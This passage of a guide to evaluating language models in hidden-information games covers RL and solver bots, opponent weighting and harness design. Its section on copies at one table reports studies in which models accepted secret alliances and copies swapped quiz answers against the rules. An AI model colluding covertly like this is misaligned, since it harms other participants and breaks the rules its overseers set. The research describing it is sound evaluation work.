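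Search is also slow. In Gin Rummy, the fair search took one to two seconds per move with 60 simulations. The best trained agent took 0.0003 seconds per move and beat the search in 69% of games.

### Training an RL bot

Self-play is the simplest way to train an RL bot, but in games of hidden information it can cycle between strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent whose copy favours rock learns to play paper, then scissors, then rock again, and anyone who knows its current policy can beat it every time. Researchers therefore designed algorithms based on methods that are guaranteed to reach equilibrium. These methods include fictitious play, counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) and double oracle, which keeps a growing set of policies and repeatedly adds a best response to an equilibrium mixture of the policies already in the set.

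*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* compared four such specialised algorithms with three general-purpose ones: PPO, PPG and magnetic mirror descent. All three are policy-gradient methods, which raise the probability of actions that led to better results and lower the probability of the rest. They also limit how much the policy can change in one update and reward some randomness, which makes self-play less likely to cycle through the same strategies.

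The researchers trained every algorithm on five games: Liar's Dice, two versions of Dark Hex and two of Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, in which players can't see each other's marks. For each algorithm and game, they tried 50 settings three times each, then retrained the best five settings ten times from new random starting points, for a total of 7,000 runs. None of the specialised algorithms outperformed the general-purpose ones on exploitability, and most did clearly worse. The results of direct matches were much the same.

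Samuel Sokota, one of the researchers, said in MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* (2026) that this had gone unnoticed partly because the field had not done the engineering needed to compare algorithms rigorously. The paper suggests another reason may be that earlier studies ran PPO with too small a bonus for randomness.

The result is good evidence that PPO is a sound starting point, but it may not hold for every game. Four of the five games are similar, and the study included only one algorithm based on each of fictitious play, double oracle and CFR. Training stopped after 10 million steps, although early tests suggested that all the algorithms were still improving at that point. The details of the general-purpose methods also matter. In Gin Rummy, Kelidari and colleagues got 15.0% against their expert with PPO and 22.5% with TRPO, a related method that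 controls the size of each update more strictly. However, they ran each only twice, and TRPO needs more computing time for the same number of steps. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* questions another standard part of PPO, the formula that estimates how much better an action was than the average.

Training partners affect how an RL bot plays as much as the algorithm does. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) varied how often its agents trained against fixed outside opponents instead of copies of themselves. One frequency produced the best results against four outside opponents (a random player, a scripted bot and two language models) but some of the worst against other trained agents. An evaluator who wants a demanding opponent should therefore test a new RL bot against several kinds of player before freezing it.

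Comparison with RL bots can also show which strong moves a language model rarely uses. In the card game used in *Alpha-Kitten*, a player under attack can pass the attack on with two extra turns, which is the strongest move available. The RL bots did so in 31.9% of their attacks, compared with 0.6% for Qwen3-30B and 3.7% for Gemma-4-31B, even though the language models' instructions stated the rule. Win rates alone would show that these models lost, but not that they rarely used this move.

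### Solver bots and best-responders

A solver bot wins chips only when the other player makes a move that does worse than some alternative against equilibrium play, such as calling a bet with the jack in Kuhn poker. It gains nothing from a second player who never bluffs with the jack, just as it only breaks even with the bot that bets and calls only with the king. Only an opponent that deviates from equilibrium can exploit the missing bluffs.

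Where a full solution exists, a solver bot provides a more meaningful zero point than a scripted expert. Kelidari and colleagues tested two learning methods in Leduc poker against a CFR solution with an exploitability of 0.026. Random play loses about 0.78 per game against it. A simple self-play learner lost 0.085. Neural fictitious self-play, one of the specialised algorithms from the comparison above, lost 0.71, but the researchers had not tuned it for this game. For full-size poker, the GTO Wizard Benchmark provides a solver bot that approximates an equilibrium.

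The Bayesian best-responder used by Kingston and colleagues is meant to be more aggressive. It works out the probability of each hidden card from the agent's actions, then plays the move with the best expected result. To interpret those actions it needs a model of the agent, and the researchers used their CFR solution. If the bot holds the queen in Kuhn poker and the agent bets after a pass, this model assumes that the agent bluffs at the equilibrium rate. The bot therefore calculates the same expected result for calling and folding, however often the agent actually bluffs. With a model fitted to an agent that never bluffs, it would always fold and save a chip each time.

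An evaluator should also record how often an opponent falls back on a default policy. The Bayesian bot did so at every decision in Goofspiel and Dark Hex, so the results from those two games provide no evidence about play against a best-responder.

Evaluators can do without a model by training a new RL agent against a frozen copy of the player they want to test. Like local best response, this exploiter gives a lower bound on what a perfect opponent would win. *VGC-Bench* (Angliss, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used this method on its best agents for two-against-two Pokémon battles. The exploiters won nearly 100% of their games in almost every case, although one of the tested agents had beaten a professional player.

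This works for neural networks that can play thousands of moves per second, but it is rarely practical with a language model. At ten seconds per move, a million moves in sequence would take 116 days. They would cost about $79,000 at 7.94 cents per turn, the average that Plomecka and colleagues report for Game Arena.

### Language models against specialists

Pokémon battles offer the most direct comparison between language models and other kinds of player. Both players choose moves at the same time, chance affects the outcome, and much of the opponent's team stays hidden until it enters the battle. *PokéChamp* (2025) describes an agent that combines a language model with lookahead search. The agent won 84% of its games against the best scripted bot and 76% against the strongest earlier language-model agent.

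Those figures are less impressive when compared with results against stronger opponents. Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026), in *The PokeAgent Challenge*, report on a 2025 competition for which they provided scripted, RL and language-model baselines. The final tournaments, one for each of two rule sets, had eight places each. Teams that had built on the organisers' RL bots took 13 of the 16 places, and independent RL and search programs took the other three. The search bot FoulPlay won one of the two tournaments, 50–14 in the final. No agent that relied mainly on a language model was among the top entries.

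The competition results understate what the language models could do, because turns had a time limit. Agents that ran short of time often switched to a simpler method or lost the game outright. The organisers have since added a leaderboard with much longer limits. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are also a poor guide to how today's models would do.

VGC-Bench is even weaker evidence about language models in general. Its language-model agent ranked one place above the random player in all four settings that Angliss and colleagues ranked, and below a bot that always picks the most powerful attack. But the model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the researchers had made little effort to build a good agent around it, and the harness chose a random move whenever a reply had the wrong format. The agent also played only 100 games per opponent, compared with 1,000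 for the others, because it was slow.

Karten and colleagues also keep old competition entries useful. They released 30 RL bots of different strengths and maintain a leaderboard where new agents can play against their baselines. During the competition they kept several strong bots private. Many teams finished slightly above the best public bot, while those that could compete with the private bots finished clearly ahead of the rest. Entrants can tune their agents against any opponent they can download, so an evaluator should keep some opponents private. The opponents should also be varied, because so many of the best entries were derived from the same RL bots that a pool of past winners could consist mostly of closely related agents. The share of games each kind of opponent gets can change the ranking.

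### Anchors and the cost of a tournament

If every model plays every other, N models need N(N − 1)/2 pairings. For 40 models that is 780, and one more model adds another 40 pairings. Game Arena starts with the same target number of games for each pair and lowers it when the results give more than 95% confidence about which model is stronger. This cut the number of games by about 62%, but the number of pairs still grows with the square of the number of models.

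With anchors, models play a fixed set of frozen opponents and don't need to play each other. If there are L anchors, N models need at most N × L pairings. For 40 models, five anchors reduce the 780 pairings to 200, and each new model adds only five. Five anchors save pairings only when there are more than 11 models. The number of paid moves breaks even at about six models, because only one player in each game against an anchor is a language model.

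*BotzoneBench* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests language models against ladders of progressively stronger bots in eight games. Five are board games in which both players see everything, and three have hidden information: two-player Texas hold'em, Mahjong and Fight the Landlord, a card game in which two players team up against a third. The bots come from Botzone, a platform to which users have uploaded more than 200,000 bots. Level 0 is a random player, and the bots at each higher level usually win 70% to 90% of their games against the level below. Where possible, a level has several bots built by different methods, so that a model can't pass by doing well against only one style of play. A model moves up if it wins at least half of its decided games.

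Opponent levels that are too far apart can hide differences between agents. In chess, four of the five leading models that Li and colleagues tested won all 16 games against the random player and then lost all 32 against the next level. The four could have differed widely in strength, but the ladder had no level in between to show it.

The results of Gemini 3 Pro, the best model overall, show a ladder that works next to one that doesn't:

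| Level | Fight the Landlord, wins–losses | Texas hold'em, wins–losses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random) | 32–0 | 13–3 |
| 1 | 56–8 | 32–28 |
| 2 | 44–20 | 32–32 |
| 3 | 32–32 | 32–30 |
| 4 | 16–47 | no bots |

In Fight the Landlord, the win rate falls steadily as the bots get stronger. In hold'em, it is about the same at levels 1, 2 and 3, so Gemini's official result of reaching the top of the ladder is weak evidence. A model exactly as strong as the bots at all three levels would pass them all about one time in six. GPT-5.2 went 30–32 at level 1 and stayed there, only a few games behind Gemini. Luck plays a large part because each match is only 20 hands long. Even against the random player, the five models won just 52 of 80 matches.

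Li and colleagues acknowledge that Botzone has few strong hold'em bots. A ladder also can't measure further improvement once models reach its top, and companies have released stronger models since this study. Evaluators can add new levels without discarding the old results, as long as they leave the existing bots unchanged.

When agents never meet, the evaluator also learns nothing about how they affect each other. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always plays rock and one that always plays paper get the same average score against an anchor that chooses at random, yet paper beats rock every time. Li and colleagues checked their ladder against a small tournament between models, and the results broadly agreed. But each pair played only four games, and the game was Reversi, which has no hidden information and so no bluffs to misread. A reasonable compromise is to rate all the models against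 anchors, then use part of the budget for direct matches between those with similar scores.

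## How the mix of opponents changes the ranking

Suppose agent A wins 90% of its games against scripted bots and 40% against RL bots, while agent B wins 70% and 55%. If scripted bots play a share s of the games and RL bots play the rest, A's overall win rate is 0.9s + 0.4(1 − s), or 0.4 + 0.5s, and B's is 0.55 + 0.15s. The two are equal at s ≈ 0.43, so A leads only if scripted bots play more than about 43% of the games.

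| Scripted bots in the pool | A's win rate | B's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50.0% | 58.0% |
| 43% | 61.4% | 61.4% |
| 50% | 65.0% | 62.5% |
| 80% | 80.0% | 67.0% |

The same calculation works for any two agents and two types of opponent. If one agent leads by a points against the first type and trails by b points against the second, it ranks higher overall only when the first type's share exceeds b/(a + b), which here is 15/(20 + 15), or about 43%. If one agent does better against every type, it ranks higher whatever the shares are, and an evaluator can check for this before choosing them.

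The accuracy of the 43% switching point depends on the four win rates used to calculate it. If each win rate comes from 200 games, the 95% interval for the switching point runs from roughly 25% to 61%. An even mix of opponents falls well inside that interval, so 800 games would not be enough to tell which agent is better against that mix.

### Exploding Kittens

*Alpha-Kitten* shows how large such differences can be in practice. It covers 1.33 million games of two-player Exploding Kittens. Each player starts with eight cards, and the draw pile of 35 contains one Exploding Kitten. A player who draws it without holding a Defuse card loses. Other cards let a player skip a draw, look at the next few cards, pass turns to the opponent or cancel the opponent's move. Neither player sees the other's hand or the order of the pile.

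The study trained agents with five recipes and saved 20 versions from each. Two rounds of tournaments reduced these to 20 finalists, and each pair of finalists then played 2,000 games. Every finalist also played four outsiders: 1,000 games each against a random player and a rule-based bot, and 200 each against two open-weight language models, Qwen3-30B and Gemma-4-31B. The language models received the same information as the agents, written as text, plus a list of legal moves. All their replies were readable, and only 21 of Gemma's 135,319 moves were illegal, so formatting errors can't explain their results.

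| Opponent | Games per model | Qwen3-30B wins | Gemma-4-31B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 trained agents | 4,000 | 10.5% | 13.3% |
| Rule-based bot | 200 | 74.0% | 84.0% |
| Random player | 200 | 50.0% | 66.0% |
| All games together | 4,400 | 15.2% | 18.9% |
| Average of the three types | | 44.8% | 54.4% |

The last two rows are calculated from the first three. Gemma is ahead of Qwen against every opponent type, so it ranks higher however the types are weighted. But Qwen's overall win rate is 15% if every game counts equally and 45% if every type does. The rule-based bot was also an easier opponent than the random player, both for the language models and for the trained agents on average, so evaluators shouldn't assume that a scripted bot is stronger than a random player.

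The recipes differed in which teachers the agents first copied and which opponents they then practised against. During practice, an agent played both its own earlier versions and fixed opponents, such as its teachers. Its earlier versions accumulated as training went on, so it met fixed opponents less often. One recipe counteracted this by requiring a fixed opponent to be picked at least 40% of the time. By the end of training, fixed opponents still accounted for nearly 60% of games under that recipe, compared with about 30% under the recipe that did best among the finalists.

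| Recipe | Finalists | Wins against language models | Against random player | Against rule-based bot | Average place among finalists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied teachers, with the 40% rule | 3 | 92.7% | 93.9% | 97.3% | 17.7 |
| Varied teachers, without the rule | 5 | 85.2% | 89.7% | 95.4% | 14.0 |
| Teachers trained by GRPO | 9 | 88.4% | 89.6% | 93.2% | 5.4 |
| Teachers trained by PPO | 1 | 87.0% | 85.9% | 91.0% | 18.0 |
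| No teachers | 2 | 87.6% | 90.2% | 94.8% | 10.0 |

GRPO is a variant of PPO that scores each game by comparing its result with the average of a group of games against the same opponent. The last column shows the ranking by number of opponents beaten.

The recipe with the 40% rule did best against outsiders but poorly against other trained agents. Its three finalists came 16th, 17th and 20th. A possible reason is that agents that mostly play copies of themselves learn to beat strong players with the same style, while varied practice prepares agents for unfamiliar opponents. *Alpha-Kitten* did not test this explanation. The results against the language models are the best evidence for it, because no agent had practised against them. The random player and the rule-based bot were among this recipe's practice opponents, so they were not really outsiders.

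Among the 20 finalists, an agent's rank hardly predicted its results against the language models. The rank correlation was −0.12 when the finalists were ranked by the number of opponents they beat and −0.28 when they were ranked by a rating based on games won. With only 20 agents, neither is clearly different from zero. The finalists were also preselected for strength, and we would expect a positive correlation in a wider field that included weak agents.

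The ranking also depended on how wins were counted. One finalist won 53.9% of its games, the second-highest share, but ranked ninth by opponents beaten, with 8 out of 19. It won about 65% of its games against those eight and narrowly lost to the other eleven. The champion won 54.5% of its games, only slightly more, but beat all 19 opponents. In an earlier round with 50 agents, the same finalist had come first by games won and eighth by opponents beaten. A pool full of easy opponents would favour an agent like this, and the champion would do better against strong ones.

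Some results can't fit any ranking. In 15% of the trios from the top 20 of that earlier round, the first agent beat the second, the second beat the third and the third beat the first. If every match were a coin toss, 25% of trios would form such a cycle, so luck may account for part of the 15%. There is better evidence in the pairwise results, where the lower-rated agent won by more than sampling error would explain in 26 of the 190 pairs among the same 20 agents. Chance would produce at most about five such pairs.

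The findings about recipes are less secure than those about rankings. The study used only one random starting point for each recipe, and the three finalists with the 40% rule are versions from a single training run. Nine of the 20 finalists came from one recipe, so an agent's rank among them depends heavily on how it does against agents from that recipe. The two language models have only about 30 billion parameters, and stronger models might fare differently against each type of opponent.

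### Changing the share of language models in a tournament

In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) changed the mix of opponents within a single pool. They ran three tournaments of Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players secretly divide a fixed budget among several battlefields. In their version, each player spreads up to 100 campaign trips over nine states and wins each state it visits more often than the opponent does. The player with more states wins the match. Every strategy played every other strategy once.

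The first tournament had 205 strategies, all from human volunteers. In the second, the researchers added one strategy from each of several language models to 207 human strategies. The third had 207 human strategies and 207 from language models. The researchers told the volunteers and the models what kind of pool they would face.

Dagaev and colleagues grouped the strategies by how many states received more than 11 trips, which is about what each state would get if the trips were divided equally. The table gives the average number of states that the human strategies in each group won per match.

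| States with more than 11 trips | Humans only | A few models added | Equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight | 4.36 | 4.63 | 5.62 |
| Seven | 4.47 | 4.72 | 5.58 |
| Six | 4.57 | 4.72 | 5.20 |
| Five | 4.66 | 4.71 | 4.86 |
| Four | 4.76 | 4.69 | 4.54 |
| Three | 4.13 | 4.01 | 3.98 |

Among humans, concentrating on four states worked best and spreading trips over eight was clearly worse. With equal numbers of humans and models, the order of the first five rows is reversed. Many models submitted a nearly equal split. In 27% of their strategies, only one state received more than 11 trips, compared with 7% of the human strategies. A player who makes 12 trips to each of eight states beats an opponent who makes 11 trips to each of the nine by eight states to one. The top row is based on only about three strategies per tournament, but the rows below it follow the same pattern.

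The reversal disappears when strategies are scored by points for winning matches instead of by states won. In the researchers' regressions, strategies with five heavily visited states earned 34 to 44 more points than near-equal splits in all three tournaments, while those with eight earned no more than near-equal splits. An eight-to-one victory counts for no more than a five-to-four victory, and the player who makes 12 trips to each of eight states loses five to four to anyone who makes 20 trips to each of five.

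Humans took all of the top ten places in every tournament, and Dagaev and colleagues conclude that humans outperform language models in this game. That conclusion depends on which models are in the pool. In the third tournament, the average score was 238 of a possible 413 for humans and 175 for the models, calculated from the published scores per model. But the 26 models included some very small ones. Four models from 2025 averaged well above the humans: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (294), xAI's Grok 4 (291), and OpenAI's GPT-5 (277) and o3 (268). If the pool had included only these four models, their average would have been higher than the humans' average.

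### When the opponents matter less

Ratings can also be quite stable. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) had ten language models play 22 social games, including Werewolf and Liar's Dice. It rated the models over the 18 competitive games on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points predicts a win rate of about 76%. It then recalculated each model's rating three times, using only its results against the top three models, the middle four or the bottom three. The ratings moved by 8 points on average, while the best and worst models were 200 points apart.

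This is good evidence that a model's broad rating within a pool of language models doesn't depend much on which of them it plays. The result may not hold for scripted or RL bots, which that check didn't include. Averaging over 18 games can also hide differences that cancel out.

A single win rate depends heavily on the opponents' strength. GPT-5-mini won 89% of its games as werewolves against other models, but only 37% against villagers that were also GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini's villagers were very good, winning 96% of games against other models' werewolves, so the 89% mostly reflects how easy the other models' villagers were to fool. The lower win rate against itself need not mean that GPT-5-mini has a special weakness there.

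### Several players at one table

In a two-player game, an agent's score against a pool of opponents is the weighted average of its scores against each one. In a game with more players, pairwise results aren't enough to calculate its score, because each opponent affects what the others do and what the agent can gain from them.

Müller and Müller (2026), in *Cattle Trade*, measured this in a four-player card game about collecting sets of four animals. Players buy animals at auction or challenge each other for them with face-down money cards. Some of these cards are worth nothing, so an offer may be a bluff. The researchers wrote three scripted bots:

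- TrackerAgent remembers every card that players have revealed, estimates how much money each opponent has left and bids just above that.
- SetRaceAgent bids aggressively for animals that bring it closer to a complete set.
- EconomyAgent limits its spending and tries to exploit opponents who are short of money.

Three kinds of bot can fill three seats in ten ways, or seven if no table has three of the same kind. The study used seven combinations, and each of six language models played four games against each one. An average player would win 7 of these 28 games. Gemini 3 Flash won 19 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite won 14. GPT-5.4 Nano won 4, DeepSeek v3.2 won 3, Claude Haiku 4.5 won 2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite won none.

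The hardest tables had two TrackerAgents, and only Gemini 3 Flash still won most of its games there. The easiest had two EconomyAgents, and all the models except Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite won a larger share there. Müller and Müller attribute the difficulty of the TrackerAgent tables to the combined pressure of two opponents that count cards. That is plausible, but each model played only eight games against each of these pairs of bots, so one lucky game could produce the difference for a model with two or three wins in total.

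The order of the weaker players also seems to depend on which opponents they face. A rating based on 70 games among language models and 28 against the bots put DeepSeek v3.2 and GPT-5.4 Nano above EconomyAgent. In the games against bots alone, both had lower average scores than EconomyAgent. This is only weak evidence, because the ratings are uncertain by about three points in either direction and the second comparison uses scores instead of ratings. All the models were inexpensive and ran at low reasoning effort, so we can infer little about the strongest models from their results.

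For games like this, evaluators need to publish the line-ups as well as the share of each opponent type. Suppose a third of the bots in a pool are TrackerAgents. If the evaluator fills three seats at random, 26% of tables will have at least two TrackerAgents. If every table has one bot of each kind, no table will. Both arrangements have the same share of TrackerAgents, but random seating produces more of the hard tables.

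### Copies of one model at the same table

Copies of the same player can distort results even if they don't help each other. *RLRF* (2025), a study of agents that compete for places in search rankings, points out that identical opponents divide their wins among themselves, so a different agent can appear to beat each of them. For example, if three copies always make the same bid in an auction and a fourth player bids higher half the time, the fourth player wins 50% of the auctions and each copy wins about 17%, although the two strategies would be even in a two-player auction.

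Copies may also help each other. In poker, this can take the form of soft play, in which two players avoid betting hard against each other, or chip dumping, in which one deliberately loses chips to the other. Players can agree to do either. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) found in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* that most of the models they tested accepted an offer of a secret alliance, and that these alliances helped the allies and hurt the other players.

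Players can coordinate without an agreement, though. In *More than Independent* (2026), copies of a language model could pass each other quiz answers through a shared wiki if they guessed the same page titles. The rules forbade sharing, and nobody told the models that the other players were copies. The average collusion rate was 17% in pairs and 56% in groups of 128. Groups that mixed different models colluded less than we would expect from averaging the rates of the single-model groups. The result is a reason to worry about tables full of copies, although swapping quiz answers is very different from playing poker.

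Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning*, suspect something similar in Liar's Poker. Each player holds hidden digits and bids on how often a digit occurs across all the hands. Their RL bot, Solly, won 9 units per 100 hands against one copy of o3. At a table with two copies of o3, Solly lost 3 per 100, while one copy won 15 and the other lost 12. Both copies bid according to their real digits and assumed that others did the same, so each bid gave the other copy accurate information. The researchers call this "a subtle form of collusion".

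Their figures only partly support that description. The successful copy won much more than Solly lost, so most of its profit must have come from the other copy. Solly's loss is small enough to be due to chance. In their games against people, Solly's results at a three-player table varied so much that even 1,000 hands would leave a standard error of about 5 units per 100 hands. The seating order may matter more than any advantage the copies had as a pair, since the winner was the copy that played just before Solly.

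The simplest precaution is to keep copies of the same model apart. He and colleagues gave every seat to a different model in games where each player plays alone. Where copies have to share a table, the evaluator can look for unusual results between pairs. OS Poker, a competition platform from the AI company Softmax, measures how much each pair of players at its six-player tables give up to each other compared with the rest of the table. It flags possible soft play and chip dumping without changing the scores. A flag doesn't prove cooperation, because one copy may just be bad at playing against the other. A more direct test is to replay the same deals with one copy replaced by a different model of similar strength. If the remaining copy then does worse against the other players, it was probably benefiting from the copy that was replaced.

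### Choosing the weights and testing them

1. **Report each opponent type separately.** Give the win rate or winnings against each type, with the number of games and the margin of error. Readers can then apply their own weights. *Alpha-Kitten* recommends at least three views of the results (a rating, a record of opponents beaten and results against outsiders) and a statement of which one supports any headline claim.

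2. **Choose the weights before the games begin, and explain them.** If the agent will face known kinds of opponent, the weights should match how often it will meet each kind. If nobody knows, equal weights per type are a reasonable default. An evaluator who cares most about bad matchups can rank agents by their worst result instead. In the example with agents A and B, this favours B, whose lowest win rate is 55% compared with A's 40%.

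3. **Keep the weights separate from the number of games.** Cheap bots can play thousands of games without dominating the result if the evaluator first averages within each type. Extra games then reduce the error for that type and leave its weight alone. In the Exploding Kittens tests, 91% of each language model's games were against trained agents, simply because there were 20 of them.

4. **Count close relatives as one family.** Nine saved versions of similar agents shouldn't get nine times the weight of a single independent bot. Some rating methods correct for duplicates and can represent circles, but the evaluator still has to decide which kinds of opponent belong in the pool.

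5. **Change the weights and see what moves.** For two types, calculate the share at which each pair of neighbouring agents changes places, along with its margin of error. For three or more, recalculate the ranking under many different sets of weights, then leave out each type in turn. Report the highest and lowest place that each agent reaches. If A and B change places at 43% and the planned share is 50%, the evaluator should report that the order depends on the mix. If they change places only at 5%, it is reasonable to say that A is better for most mixes of these two types.

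6. **With several players, vary whole tables.** Publish every line-up, rotate the seats and compare tables that differ in one opponent. Four games per line-up are too few to tell whether a table is hard or the cards were bad.

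## Designing the text interface

RL bots and solver bots connect directly to the program that runs the game, while a language model needs a harness. Its builder has to choose what to show the model, how much to explain and what to do after a mistake, and some of these choices change results more than switching models does.

### One decision, step by step

Suppose that in a hand of Kuhn poker the first player has the jack and bets, and a language model in the second seat has the queen. The decision goes through these stages:

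1. The game program stores the full state: the jack, the queen, the king face down and the bet.
2. A visibility filter copies only what the second player may know, which is its own card, its seat and the betting so far.
3. The harness writes these facts into a prompt, together with the rules.
4. The model replies in text.
5. A parser extracts the chosen action from the reply.
6. The game program checks whether that action is legal.
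7. If the parser finds no action, or the action is illegal, the harness either asks again or plays a fallback action.

The prompt could look like this:

> Two players play a game with three cards, ranked from lowest to highest: a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts 1 chip into the pot and receives one card. The third card stays face down. Player 1 acts first and can PASS or BET 1 more chip. After a PASS, player 2 can also PASS or BET. A player who faces a bet can FOLD, which gives the pot to the other player, or CALL by adding 1 chip. After a CALL or two PASSES, the higher card wins the pot. You are player 2. Your card is the queen. Player 1 has bet. The pot holds 3 chips. Your goal is to win as many chips as you can on average over many hands. Your legal actions are CALL and FOLD. Think it through, then write ACTION: and one of these words on the last line.

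A usable reply would be "Player 1 has the king or is bluffing with the jack. If I fold, I lose my ante. Calling costs 1 chip to win 3, so it pays if more than a quarter of these bets are bluffs. I think they are." followed by "ACTION: CALL" on the last line. The parser should read only that line. A parser that searched the whole reply for the first legal action would find "fold" and record a fold instead of a call.

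*MAGE* (2026) uses a similar prompt for Kuhn poker, but it names the game and calls the model an expert at it. The sample above leaves the name out, although a strong model will probably recognise the game anyway.

If the harness asks for a single action, a model that always gives the same reply can't match equilibrium play, which calls with this queen one time in three. The harness could instead ask for a probability for each action and draw the move itself. That would test whether the model can state a good mixture, which is a different skill from producing one over many hands.

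Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, built a harness with all these stages for nine-player Werewolf. After the parser, an extra step removes or rejects text that doesn't belong in the game, such as remarks about being an AI. The harness logs the parsed action, retries and fallbacks for every decision, so researchers can trace a strange vote to its source.

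### Withholding hidden facts by code

If a prompt includes the first player's jack and an instruction to ignore it, nobody can be sure from the model's moves whether it used the card. Gao and colleagues therefore enforce secrecy in code. Only the game program stores the players' roles. Before each decision, a separate component collects what one player may see: the public events, that player's private events, who is alive and which kinds of action are allowed. It passes these on as plain data, so the code that calls the model has no link back to the game's memory.

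*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, used for Werewolf. Every event lists the players who may see it, and a central program delivers it only to them. Each model also returns its private reasoning and its public message in separate fields, so a werewolf's plans don't reach the villagers.

Evaluators can test a visibility filter the same way they test a search bot, by changing only the hidden cards. The prompts before and after the change must match character for character, so evaluators don't need to call a model.

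The text can also reveal information about the opponent. In the sample poker hand that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues publish, the seats are labeled with the names of the two models, so a player could use any information it has about the opposing model. Neutral labels such as "player 1" avoid this.

### Giving bots and models the same information

An RL bot takes numbers as input instead of text. In Kuhn poker it needs only five numbers. Three mark its card, one gives its seat and one shows whether it faces a bet. For a queen in the second seat facing a bet, the numbers are 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The sample prompt gives the same facts in words. The text and the numbers carry the same information about the game if two situations produce the same text exactly when they produce the same numbers. In Kuhn poker, both versions should distinguish the same 12 information sets.

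The simplest way to give language models and trained agents the same information is to generate both inputs from one record that excludes anything hidden from the player. In *Alpha-Kitten*, that record was the trained agents' input, which consisted of 512 numbers covering the player's hand, the discards, the size of the opponent's hand, the turns owed and any cards the player had peeked at. Evaluators can check the text with a program that rebuilds the numbers from it and compares them with the originals. A mismatch means that one kind of player may know more than the other.

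A text interface can give all players the same information and still omit something the rules entitle them to know. When a player in *Alpha-Kitten* had the chance to cancel an opponent's card, the observation showed that a card was pending but not which of seven types it was. This affected 11.3% of decisions. It favoured nobody, but it made the choice harder than it is for people at a real table. Each trained agent had also practised with this input for up to 1.25 million games, so players with equal information were not equally prepared.

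A harness can add facts that follow from what the player sees, such as the strength of its hand. This reveals nothing hidden, but the model no longer has to work out those facts itself. Li, Wang and Huang (2026), in *PokerSkill*, cite a hand in which Claude Opus 4.6 held a four and a seven, with two more fours on the board. The model described its hand as a king and a queen without a pair. A line in the prompt saying "you have three fours" would have prevented the mistake. That line would be reasonable in a test of betting, but it would hide a serious weakness in a test of unaided play.

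The format matters too, even when the facts are the same. Game Arena writes poker hands in the style of the PokerStars website because models' training data probably includes many such records. For chess, it gives the position in a compact notation and also lists the moves so far, because some earlier models had trouble reading the notation.

### Listing the legal moves

RL bots usually have a mask that rules out illegal moves, and a list of legal moves gives a language model the same help. The list also makes errors rare, as the Exploding Kittens games showed. But working out which moves are legal can be part of the skill, which is an argument against providing a list.

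Game Arena gives models no list of legal moves in chess or poker. In chess, its strongest Gemini model needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 always needed more than five and often more than ten. In games with many retries, only about 10% to 20% of the retries came in the first half of the game. A common error was leaving the king in check. Such errors show that a model has lost track of the position, but they are weak evidence of how well it plans when it tracks the position correctly.

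A list of legal moves can reveal hidden information. In Dark Hex, for example, a list of the empty cells would show where the opponent's stones are. The harness should build the list from what the player knows, and word its error messages so that they don't leak hidden information either.

Illegal moves can also provide evidence about a player's beliefs. In *Age of LLM*, Ricci (2026) had 15 models play 54 matches of a war game on a 13 × 7 grid, where each side sees only the area around its own units and buildings. Of the models' 5,258 actions, 295 were illegal. Ricci attributes about 58% of these to losing track of the hidden state: 101 involved cells that were out of view, 55 involved units that were missing or belonged to someone else, and 14 were attacks on cells with no valid target. The 58% may be too high, because a model that correctly guesses where an enemy is hiding and attacks that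 cell gets the same rejection, even though its only mistake is about the rules.

Error rates ranged from 1.1% for Gemini Pro 3.1 to 8.6% for Grok 4.3. Models with more errors tended to score fewer points, but the correlation was only −0.35, which could easily be chance with 15 models.

### What to do after an illegal reply

| Harness | First response | Last resort |
|---|---|---|
| Game Arena, chess | Up to three retries | The model loses the game |
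| Game Arena, poker | One retry | Check, or fold if facing a bet |
| Game Arena, Werewolf | Retries up to a limit | The model forfeits its turn |
| *Alpha-Kitten* | No retry | Random legal move |
| Age of LLM | Retry if unreadable, no retry if illegal | The model loses one of its three actions that turn |
| Gao and colleagues, Werewolf | Parser and clean-up step | Safe legal action where possible |

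Letting the model retry after an invalid reply prevents a formatting error from deciding a game, but it also gives the model a second attempt at the decision, and a message that explains the mistake coaches the model. For chess, Game Arena limits the retry message to a statement that the move was illegal and a request for another. Making the model lose the game after an invalid reply is the harshest rule and makes sense only if the evaluator wants reliability to count heavily.

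The number of chips an agent loses to a fallback action depends on the opponent. Suppose an agent in the second seat of Kuhn poker follows the equilibrium policy whenever the harness can parse its reply. The table shows how many chips it loses on average for each reply the harness can't parse.

| Opponent in the first seat | Check or fold | Random legal move |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium player with α = 0, which never opens with a bet | 0.056 | 0.111 |
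| Always-bet bot | 1.111 | 0.611 |

Against the equilibrium player, the agent can always check, which is a small mistake and only with the king. Against the always-bet bot, the supposedly safe action is to fold every hand, including the king. If the harness can't read 5% of replies and folds in their place, the agent loses half of the 0.111 chips per hand that it would otherwise win from this bot. If the harness plays random moves instead, the agent loses about a quarter. The same formatting errors therefore lose more chips in a pool of aggressive opponents, and the choice of fallback can affect the ranking.

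Random replacement moves add luck and can hide errors by weak agents. Qwen3-30B only broke even against the random player at Exploding Kittens, so random replacements might hardly have lowered its score there.

A reasonable default is to allow one retry without an explanation, then use a fallback that the evaluator has announced in advance. The results should include how often each was needed.

### How much history to give

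In poker, Game Arena gives each model the full text of the earlier hands in its 100-hand match. It also reveals both players' cards after every hand, even if one player folded. This makes it easier to learn an opponent's habits, but it changes the game, because a successful bluff normally stays secret.

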